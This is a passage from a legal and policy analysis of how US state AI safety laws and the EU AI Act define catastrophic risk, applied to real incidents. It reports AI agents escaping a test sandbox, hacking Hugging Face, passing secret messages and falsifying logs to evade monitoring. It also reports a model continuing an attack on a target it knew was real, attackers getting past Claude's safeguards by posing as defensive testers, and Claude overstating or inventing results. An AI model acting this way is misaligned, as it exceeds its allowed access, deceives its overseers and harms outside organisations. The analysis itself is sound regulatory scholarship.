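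The chairs of the drafting groups said they shortened the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. They considered the removed risks serious but better addressed by the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

CDT answered that these laws leave gaps. The two digital markets laws apply only to certain large companies, and the Digital Markets Act does not require any assessment of fundamental rights. The rules on high-risk AI systems cover recruitment software, but they require its developer to address only risks that can be reduced through the software's design or by giving users technical information. A small firm that builds on a biased model usually cannot retrain it.

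The chairs' argument is strongest where harm depends on how a customer uses the model. An employer can check which applicants its software rejects, while the model's developer may never see those decisions. But the developer is often the only company able to correct a fault in the model, so regulating the employer is not a full substitute for regulating the developer. The argument is also weaker than it was in March 2025, because the EU has since postponed the high-risk rules for recruitment software until December 2027.

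The final text addressed some of the critics' objections. It kept four mandatory risks but clearly required the wider search, and it added public mental health and concentration of power to the examples. It also kept the condition that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. In a statement published with the final code, the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter urged the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission follows that advice, companies will find it easier to rule out discrimination as a systemic risk.

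Some developers thought even the final code went too far. Meta declined to sign it in July 2025, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the act.

The European Commission plans to review the code at least every two years, so the first review should happen by mid-2027. Its public guide to the code, last updated on 20 July 2026, mentions no revision since the code was published.

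## What firms assess and report under each definition

The Code of Practice lets signatories decide which risks to add to the four mandatory ones and how much risk to accept. SB 53 gives large developers more freedom, because they set their own thresholds for catastrophic risk and choose their own safeguards.

### What each definition obliges a developer to do

SB 53, as AGORA reproduces it, requires a developer to describe in its framework how it "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, and how it reviews those safeguards before releasing a model. The act sets no minimum standard for any of these topics, so a company that honestly describes a modest approach and follows it has probably complied. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis*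 (2026) concludes that the act merely provides "disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the act's requirements, because a company must also follow its published framework and publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to it.

The AI Act requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risk. A provider that fully follows its own framework can still break the law if its safeguards are too weak.

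New York's original act went furthest, because it prohibited large developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Suppose tests show that a model can guide a trained chemist through making a nerve agent, and that a trick posted online defeats its safeguards within an hour. Under the original act, a court could well have found the risk unreasonable and the release unlawful, even if the developer had never promised to withhold such a model. In California, releasing the model would violate the act if the developer's framework promised not to release a model in that condition. Otherwise, the developer could release it as long as it published an honest summary of its assessment.

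New York's 2026 rewrite dropped the ban and adopted California's approach. The ban would have been hard to follow in practice because developers would have had to predict what a court would later call unreasonable, but it set a limit that a company could not loosen by editing its own policy. The EU now comes closest to such a limit. A signatory of the code may not release the nerve agent model until it has reduced the risk to a level it can justify as acceptable, and the Commission can dispute that justification.

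Opinions differ on how well California can check what companies say. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own practices while empowering government bodies to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that the act provides no systematic way to verify compliance and that enforcement therefore depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism seems fair for now. California receives incident reports and summaries of internal assessments, but its act, unlike the one in Illinois, does not require regular audits.

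### One document for California and the EU

OpenAI and Anthropic each use one compliance document for several laws, and each keeps a separate voluntary policy.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it says shows how its practices align with both SB 53 and the EU code (OpenAI, 2026). The document serves as OpenAI's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of its Safety and Security Framework in the EU. In it, OpenAI uses "systemic risk" to mean both catastrophic risk and systemic risk.

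OpenAI's framework covers the code's four specified systemic risks, and its definitions of CBRN risk and cyber offence follow the code closely. OpenAI adds autonomous murder, assault, extortion and theft to the loss of control category to cover the crimes in California's definition. These crimes fit awkwardly there, because a model that steals on its user's orders is still under the user's control, but including them means the framework addresses every cause on California's list.

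OpenAI's tiers for CBRN weapons describe only biological and chemical threats. The company explains that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, although the code always requires tiers for the four specified risks. OpenAI may have given the AI Office more detail than its public summary contains.

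OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The argument is reasonable for influence operations, which depend partly on fake accounts and coordinated posting that a test of the model alone would miss. It is less convincing for persuasion, since a developer can measure people's opinions before and after they talk to a model.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025. In the announcement, Anthropic said the framework was for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", and listed the risks it covered as cyber offence, CBRN threats, and AI sabotage and loss of control. By July 2026, Anthropic (2026) was describing the framework as also covering harmful manipulation, so its list matched the EU's four risks.

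A single document covering both the EU code and SB 53 is practical because their duties overlap heavily. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, combines the two and marks the source of each passage. A combined document can also extend the EU's wider list of risks to California. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to address election interference, but it does require OpenAI to follow its own framework, which includes that risk. However, OpenAI has made few specific promises about election interference, so there is little for California to enforce.

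### Voluntary policies alongside the legal ones

OpenAI's voluntary policy is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Both companies say these policies can go beyond what the law requires.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July. Its thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development. Anthropic also says it studies discrimination and election integrity, but lists this work separately from the risks in either framework.

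SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its frontier AI framework and to explain material changes to it, but does not expressly extend those duties to the developer's separate safety policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urges Anthropic to reverse what it calls a "walk-back on pause commitments" in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy. If those commitments appeared only in that voluntary policy, SB 53 did not require Anthropic to justify the change. Anthropic had argued in December 2025 that the act would stop companies from quietly abandoning their transparency practices. That protection is weaker for promises that a company leaves out of its framework, although a misleading public statement about how it manages catastrophic risk could still violate the act.

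### Which risks other developers cover

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of 12 companies in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. Nearly all covered biological weapons and cyberattacks in some form, but they differed on most other risks.

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework that September. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the framework's threshold for this risk was exploratory. Google DeepMind chose the risk areas that "early research" identified as most likely to lead to severe harm, but Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) found no description of a formal method behind the choice.

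Meta's policy covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. That list would be too short for SB 53, whose definition also includes nuclear and radiological weapons and loss of control. Meta's most serious threshold also required a model to "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Under that test, Meta could have disregarded a model that only sped up work a terrorist group could have done without it. SB 53 requires only a material contribution. Meta did consider how much help a model gave in its lower thresholds.

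xAI's listed risks were malicious use and loss of control. Manipulation was not among them, even though xAI had signed the chapter of the EU code that makes it mandatory.

| Developer and document | Main risks covered | Harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control | Yes, without published tiers |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | No |
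| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework (as described in July 2026) | CBRN, cyber offence, sabotage and loss of control | Yes |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (as described in July 2026) | Chemical and biological weapons, misaligned systems, automated research | No |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | CBRN, cyberattacks, automated AI research, misalignment | Yes, with an exploratory threshold |
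| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (as compared in December 2025) | Cybersecurity, chemical and biological weapons | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (as compared in December 2025) | CBRN and cyber weapons, loss of control | Not listed |

None of these documents lists discrimination, privacy or another fundamental right as a separate risk category. OpenAI comes closest, by including threats to democratic processes under manipulation. In METR's comparison, only the chipmaker NVIDIA and the AI developer Cohere named discrimination. NVIDIA listed unlawful discrimination "at-scale", and Cohere listed outputs that lead to an illegal discriminatory outcome.

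The omission may partly reflect how companies look for risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored most developers near zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks, because their policies focused on fixed categories such as CBRN weapons. The EU code's open search is meant to correct this habit. A company could have considered discrimination in that search and ruled it out, but the published frameworks do not record such a decision.

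### How severe the harm must be for the firms

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage of "hundreds of billions of dollars". The lowest figures that fit those words are 2,000 people and $200 billion, which are about 40 times and 200 times California's respective thresholds. Even the NotPetya attack would fall far short of OpenAI's financial threshold. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the gravest risks receive enough attention, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

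The financial test is wider in one respect because it counts economic damage, which would include the lost production that SB 53's definition of property may leave out.

OpenAI's newer compliance document describes systemic risk as including a risk of "greater than 50 fatalities or $1 billion" in property losses from a single incident. These figures are close to those in California's SB 53, but they leave out serious injuries. A chemical release that seriously injured 60 people and killed nobody would meet the threshold in SB 53 but not this one. OpenAI gives the figures only as an example of severe harm, so it could still treat the release as a systemic risk. When it assesses risks under SB 53, however, it should count serious injuries as well as deaths.

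| Source | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 killed (given as an example) | $1 billion in property damage or loss (given as an example) |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage |
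| Google DeepMind, CBRN threshold | "Severe scale" | "Severe scale" |

Google DeepMind's wording is more typical. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every developer below 25 percent on how well it defined the risk it would tolerate, partly because many thresholds used words such as "severe" without measurable conditions. The Future of Life Institute wants Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

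Companies usually test what a model can do, rather than how many deaths it could cause. The second of three CBRN tiers in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework repeats the "High" threshold of its Preparedness Framework almost word for word. A model meets either threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI therefore changed its severity figure from thousands to 50 but kept essentially the same capability test.

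This makes sense for biological weapons, where the exact casualty figure hardly matters, but less so for cyberattacks, where a model might be able to carry out a $2 billion attack on its own but not a $200 billion one. A tier designed around the larger figure could miss attacks that California's definition covers.

In its template, METR suggests a measurable capability threshold, which a model reaches when it succeeds half of the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Different evaluators could check whether a model had reached this threshold, but they couldn't tell from the result alone whether the expected damage exceeded $1 billion.

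### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

In February 2026, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the group said this rating required safeguards against misalignment (a model deceiving its developer or sabotaging its work) and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

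OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said it needed the extra safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model.

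The disputed wording is in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model with High cyber capability, with no other condition. In a separate column on risk, OpenAI writes that such a model could bypass the company's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. OpenAI treated those words as a condition on the safeguards.

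The Midas Project's reading fits the safeguards column better. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the text did not look ambiguous. But a second table in the framework gives OpenAI's reading some support, because it lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response to long-range autonomy. The complaint also has a factual gap, because the requirement concerns large-scale internal use and the public release alone would not prove a violation.

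OpenAI treated uncertainty about the model's cyber capability differently from uncertainty about its autonomy. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, its safety report on the model, OpenAI says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model reached the High cyber threshold but treated it as High anyway. OpenAI also lacked a definitive test for autonomy, but it concluded from indirect tests that the model fell short. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, it would have applied the safeguards even on its own reading.

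A sincere misreading would not necessarily excuse the company. SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith applies only to the rule against misleading statements, not to the separate duty to comply with a published framework.

The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public finding on the complaint appears to have followed. The attorney general's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI makes broader allegations.

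The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned a threshold and a safeguard that OpenAI had chosen and set out in its own document, and most of the evidence came from OpenAI's own tests. Nobody argued about whether the model could kill more than 50 people or destroy $1 billion of property. The statutory definition required the company to write a framework but did little to decide what it had to do with this model.

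This arrangement gives companies a reason to make vague promises. OpenAI faced the complaint because it had tied a specific safeguard to a specific threshold. Three months later, it published its Frontier Governance Framework, whose middle cyber tier closely follows the old High threshold but has no particular safeguard attached. The company promises "appropriate" measures and says it will not release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. A watchdog would find it much harder to show that OpenAI had broken that promise. New York's law may limit the problem because, as Kodama and Chen note, it requires more detailed frameworks than California's.

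Companies also have to revise thresholds as their models improve. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework as its Astra model approached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that threshold. The 2025 version of the framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that it considered adequate.

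The highest cyber tier in OpenAI's May 2026 compliance framework uses nearly the same words as the Critical threshold, so Astra has apparently reached that tier too. The EU code requires at least one tier that a model has not yet reached, which means OpenAI needs to add another.

### What developers must report after something goes wrong

In the state laws, a "critical safety incident" is one of four events:

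- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the last type of incident, in which a model deceives its developer, can occur without any harm. Deceiving a customer is not enough, and the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it. Suppose a coding agent falsifies its activity log so that the developer's monitoring system will let it finish a task. The developer would have to report this only if the falsification showed that the model was materially more likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Companies might disagree about whether it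 was a harmless shortcut or evidence that the model could hide a cyberattack.

Because of the injury requirement, a developer would not have to report the theft of its model's weights as a critical safety incident unless somebody was hurt. This would be true even if a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a leading model. The thieves might then remove the safeguards and use the model for years.

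The EU's "serious incident" covers more events and does not require a catastrophe. Kodama and Chen list the categories that signatories of the code must report:

- serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights
- a person's death
- serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

The AI Act's test for fundamental rights is whether there was a breach of EU law that protects them. A signatory would therefore have to report the theft of the model's weights even if nobody was injured.

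The difference is just as large for accidents. If a hospital's model miscalculated a dose and one patient died, the death could be a serious incident in the EU. In California, the same error could kill 80 patients without being a critical safety incident, because it involves no weapon, crime or loss of control. If loss of control does cause the harm, however, one minor injury is enough in California, because this part of the act's definition requires only "bodily injury", without the word "serious".

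EU providers may therefore have to report harms they never assessed. A signatory could decide in its open search that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model. If recruitment software built on the model then rejected thousands of applicants in breach of EU equality law, this could still be a serious incident. Signatories must consider past incidents when they search for risks, so the report would also inform the next risk assessment.

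The contents of the reports also differ. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. Kodama and Chen explain that a report under the code must include an analysis of the root cause, the chain of events and any corrective measures. Signatories must also tell their customers and users how to report incidents. This helps because a developer may never see what happens inside a hospital or a recruitment firm.

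### Which risks each law requires firms to address

In the table below, "required" means that a developer must address the risk in its framework or assessment, though it chooses most of its thresholds itself. The entries for the American laws apply only if the possible harm is large enough to meet the statutory limits. The EU column applies to signatories of the code.

| Risk | Current state laws | New York's original act (repealed) | EU Code of Practice |
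|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-level help with CBRN weapons | Required | Required | Required |
| Cyberattack by a model acting alone | Required | Required | Required |
| Help with a cyberattack that people direct | Absent, on the likelier reading | Arguably required | Required |
| Autonomous murder, assault, extortion or theft | Required | Required | Firm's judgment, unless one of the four specified risks covers it |
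| Loss of control | Required | Required only if it could lead to a weapon or crime | Required |
| Manipulation of elections or public opinion | Absent | Absent, unless criminal | Required |
| Fatal errors, such as wrong drug doses | Absent | Absent, unless criminal in a human | Firm's judgment |
| Large-scale discrimination | Absent | Absent | Firm's judgment |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | Firm's judgment |

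## The definitions applied to five real events

An event can matter under these laws because the harm it caused meets the definition, or because it points to a danger that the developer should already have assessed. A hack that does little damage may not meet the definition but may still be evidence of such a danger. The two tests can give very different results, as the five events or groups of events below show. New York and Illinois copied the wording of California's SB 53, so the results under SB 53 apply to all three states.

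No court has applied the definitions to these events, so the results are only analysis. Some of the events happened before the laws took effect, but the analysis treats each law as if it had been in force. It also assumes that each model exceeded the state laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. Developers rarely publish how many operations they used to train a model, and some of these models may have fallen below the threshold.

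### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that attackers had used Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into the networks of companies and government agencies. Its report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and chemical manufacturers, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the agent did 80 to 90 percent of the work. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each campaign.

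The harm fails SB 53's size test. Nobody died, and Anthropic gave no estimate of the losses. Copying secret files can damage intangible property, since a trade secret is worth less once a competitor has it, but nothing in the report suggests a loss near $1 billion.

The agent's conduct was plainly a cyberattack, so if the losses had been large enough, the result would have depended on whether human oversight was "meaningful". The attackers chose the targets, and Anthropic describes them approving the move from reconnaissance to active intrusion, the use of stolen credentials and the final choice of data to take. This oversight was probably meaningful if the test is who controlled the outcome, which is the likelier reading of the act. The attackers' supervision was also more than a formality because they had to check Claude's work, which Anthropic found often overstated results and sometimes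 invented them.

But other attackers might skip the approvals, and a different target, such as a payment network, could lose more than $1 billion. The attackers got past Claude's safeguards partly by telling it the work was defensive testing for a security company. Once Anthropic knew that, a similar attack with less supervision was foreseeable, and SB 53 would require the company to assess that risk.

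The losses again appear too small to meet New York's repealed definition of critical harm. The approvals would also count more easily as "meaningful human intervention" than as supervision, because each one changed what the agent did next.

The EU code's cyber offence risk includes attacks that people direct, so Anthropic has to assess campaigns like this one even if future attackers always supervise the agent.

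### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The Record reported in November that the FBI blamed North Korea. According to Futurism's report on Binance's investigation, the thieves prepared for months, conducted sham job interviews and hijacked an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post that the tool, which belonged to Binance, was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI.

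The loss is more than six times SB 53's dollar limit, and the theft appears to have been a single incident.

The next test is whether a frontier model materially contributed. If the hijacked tool ran on a small model, the theft falls outside the act. If it ran on a frontier model, the answer depends on what the thieves gained from it. The tool would be a material contribution if it gave them access they could not otherwise have had, even though the sham interviews also mattered, but probably not if it only saved them time searching through files.

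Human oversight is the harder test to pass, and it probably rules out the provision on autonomous conduct, because thieves who take over a tool and tell it what to do are supervising it. The months of preparation also suggest that they directed the operation carefully. The provision would apply only if the tool carried out an important part of the theft by itself, for example by moving through Binance's systems for hours after one instruction.

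The wording would make it difficult for a lawyer to argue instead that the tool evaded its user's control because it stopped serving Binance and began serving the thieves. A hijacked tool has not obviously evaded anyone, just as a stolen car has not evaded its owner. The argument would be stronger if the model had ignored Binance's attempts to shut it down.

Developers must still assess the risk that a model could steal on this scale without supervision, because SB 53 lists autonomous theft. It is less clear that the law requires them to assess how easily outsiders could hijack and direct a model inside a customer's network, though that may be the more pressing danger for a bank or an exchange.

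The theft also meets the dollar threshold for critical harm, and theft was one of the many crimes the old definition covered. But the thieves' instructions would probably count as meaningful intervention, and the clause on intervening human actors would have been a further obstacle.

In the EU, the fact that people directed the tool would not exempt the developer. The code's definition of cyber offence refers to "enabling" attacks, which is wide enough to cover both a model that helps attackers and one that, as here, is a weak point in the victim's defences. The developer could still argue that only helping attackers counts. The theft might also be a serious incident, since the AI Act's definition includes serious harm to property that an AI system causes indirectly.

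### AI agents that escaped from tests

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) said it had been measuring its models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards switched off. The test environment gave the agents no direct internet access. They found a previously unknown software flaw, used it to get online and broke into Hugging Face to take the answers to the test. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

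According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. In late May, an OpenAI team had seen models reaching the internet, and staff who looked into a further alert on 27 June decided the test did not need to stop.

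OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs, the earliest in April, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so they reached these systems without breaking out. They mostly assumed that the real systems were part of the exercise. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued anyway, while a newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

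Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI's disclosure, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

#### How SB 53 covers internal use

SB 53 applies even to models that a company never releases. In AGORA's copy of the text, a large developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The developer must also review its safeguards before using a model extensively internally.

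Developers send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The summaries are confidential and exempt from California's public records law. A developer must publish a report on a model only when it deploys the model, and giving an outside company access mainly to evaluate the model does not count as deployment. OpenAI's prototype might therefore never appear in a public report, even though the framework, the confidential summaries and the duty to report incidents all applied to it.

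The harm at Hugging Face had one of the causes on SB 53's list, and arguably two. The agents carried out a cyberattack that nobody had asked for, with no meaningful supervision, and they evaded OpenAI's control by breaking out of the test environment. Anthropic's incidents also fit the cyberattack provision. Anthropic had told its models to attack only fictional targets, and it took up to three months to notice that they had attacked real ones. The incidents fit the provision on evading control less well, because the models used a connection that people had left open.

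Size decides all of these cases. Nobody was hurt, and no published estimate of the losses comes near $1 billion.

A group of agents that can break into a well-defended technology company without being instructed to might do far more damage to a hospital network or a bank. OpenAI had warnings from late May, so by July that risk was foreseeable on any reading, and SB 53 required the company to assess it. California's attorney general has since subpoenaed OpenAI over the incidents (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

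#### Whether California required a report

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for OpenAI to report it, according to Mission Local.

Because nobody was hurt and the losses were too small, the breach could be a critical safety incident only under the category for models that deceive their developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that the breach met every element of that category. They noted that the agents may simply have used every available means to solve the task, and that nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they had done.

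About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Later evidence makes deception easier to show. According to Mission Local, the research organisations METR and Redwood Research reported in late August that the agents had left one another secret messages and falsified parts of their own activity logs. Falsifying a log is a deceptive technique in the ordinary sense, and it interferes with monitoring.

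The exception for evaluations probably does not help OpenAI. It applies only to the deception category, and only where the test was designed to elicit the deception. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. Mission Local overstates the exception when it describes the law as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation".

The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element, because the losses were limited and almost any improvement in a model's abilities could make its mistakes more serious. But the requirement concerns what the event shows about future risk, and the damage already done is only part of the evidence. Hundreds of agents cooperated to attack an outside company while falsifying their records, which shows a problem of control as well as a gain in ability. The case for a report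 now looks stronger than it did when Snow spoke, though it is still disputable. Anthropic's incidents are easier to classify, because nothing in its account suggests that its models deceived the company.

New York's original act would probably have required OpenAI to report the breach, even though it was far too small to be critical harm. The act separately defined "safety incident" to include a model acting autonomously "other than at the request of a user", with or without deception, if the event gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

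#### The EU's research exemption

Signatories of the EU code must assess both loss of control and cyber offence, however much damage a particular event does. But Article 2(8) of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development activity on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters's analysis from the European think tank cep, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the act's reporting rules. The prototype was unreleased, and the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models on the market.

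The Commission reads the exclusion more narrowly. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports that an official told Euronews the Commission would not enforce the act during testing, but that the act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission reportedly compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent enters service by escaping during development.

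Scannell's position fits the wording better. Under the act, a provider places a model on the market when it first supplies the model for distribution or use in the course of business, and OpenAI did not supply the prototype to anyone. An effect on the EU market is part of the definition of systemic risk, but Article 2(8) does not mention it. The article has an exception for testing in real-world conditions, but the act defines such testing as a trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and an escape does not fit that definition well.

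The Commission has a better argument where a model was already on sale. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and two of the three models in Anthropic's incidents were Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5. If one of these models was already on the EU market when it was tested, the exclusion for pre-market testing would no longer apply. Article 55 would then require the company to assess risks from the model's development, release and use. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

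OpenAI has reported at least one related event, in which its agents took over a dormant German wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another. The Commission confirmed receiving an incident report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The report does not establish whether the act applied. The Commission does not treat reporting as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

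#### Where the Commission's inquiries stand

The Commission first used its new powers in August 2026, when it demanded information about security and copyright from leading developers, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the hacks, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the act's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission.

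Stanciuc reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies, but it had not opened either by early December. The Commission has not found that either company broke the law, and opening an investigation would not amount to such a finding.

### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to undress people in photographs or put them in sexual poses. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a sample to estimate that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January 2026 and announced further restrictions the following week.

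The Grok episode falls outside SB 53's definition because the harm did not have a cause the act lists. Making a sexual image of someone without consent does not involve a weapon, and it is neither a cyberattack nor one of the four listed crimes. Grok also did what its users asked, so it did not evade their control. The episode would fall outside the definition even if a court accepted the arguments that severe psychological harm is a "serious injury", which the act leaves undefined, and that more than 50 people suffered it, and treated the whole episode as one incident. xAI therefore had no duty under SB 53 to assess this risk beforehand.

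On 16 January, California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter that relied on other state laws, namely those against non-consensual intimate images, child sexual abuse material and unfair business practices.

New York's repealed definition covered many more crimes, and the state's penal law prohibits some sharing of fake intimate images. The state would first have had difficulty meeting the size test, and would also have had to explain why a user's request for each image was not meaningful human intervention.

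Under the EU definition, the harm clearly affected a protected interest, since fundamental rights include privacy and dignity, and it affected very large numbers of people. The result depends on whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities, and xAI could argue that much weaker image models can do the same thing. A critic could reply that Grok did it instantly, for free and in public replies, but those features come from the way X built Grok into its network and are weak evidence of how capable the model was.

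xAI signed the code's safety chapter, so it still had to consider the risk in its open search, which covers non-consensual intimate images. It could then have concluded that the risk was not systemic, for the reason just given, although the breach of people's rights might still have been a serious incident.

On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened formal proceedings under the EU's Digital Services Act to examine whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, including the spread of illegal sexual images. It also asked whether X had sent it a risk assessment before introducing the features, as the act requires for changes with a critical effect on a platform's risks. The act does not require a model to be unusually capable, so the Commission did not have to decide whether Grok was. Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened a separate inquiry under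 the GDPR in February.

The AI Act was not a practical alternative in January because the European Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until August, and the EU had not yet adopted its ban on AI systems made to produce such images. A similar case could now fall under that ban. The Commission says that the AI Office enforces the act's prohibitions for AI systems built into very large platforms.

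### Deaths linked to chatbot conversations

Several families have sued AI companies over suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots. In October 2024, a mother in Florida sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after the death of her 14-year-old son. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old in California sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, discouraged their son from confiding in his family and gave him harmful information. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California, four of them over suicides.

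These complaints contain the families' allegations, not court findings. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the California teenager's death and said that ChatGPT repeatedly directed him to sources of help. Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the Florida case, so it ended without a verdict. Deaths like these usually have several causes, and a court would have to decide how much the chatbot contributed.

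Even if every allegation were true, SB 53's single-incident rule would exclude the deaths, because each person died after separate conversations, at a different time and place. A family's lawyer would find it hard to argue that the incident was the release of one faulty version of a model to millions of people at once. Under the act, the incident must involve the model doing one of the listed things, and releasing a model is something the developer does.

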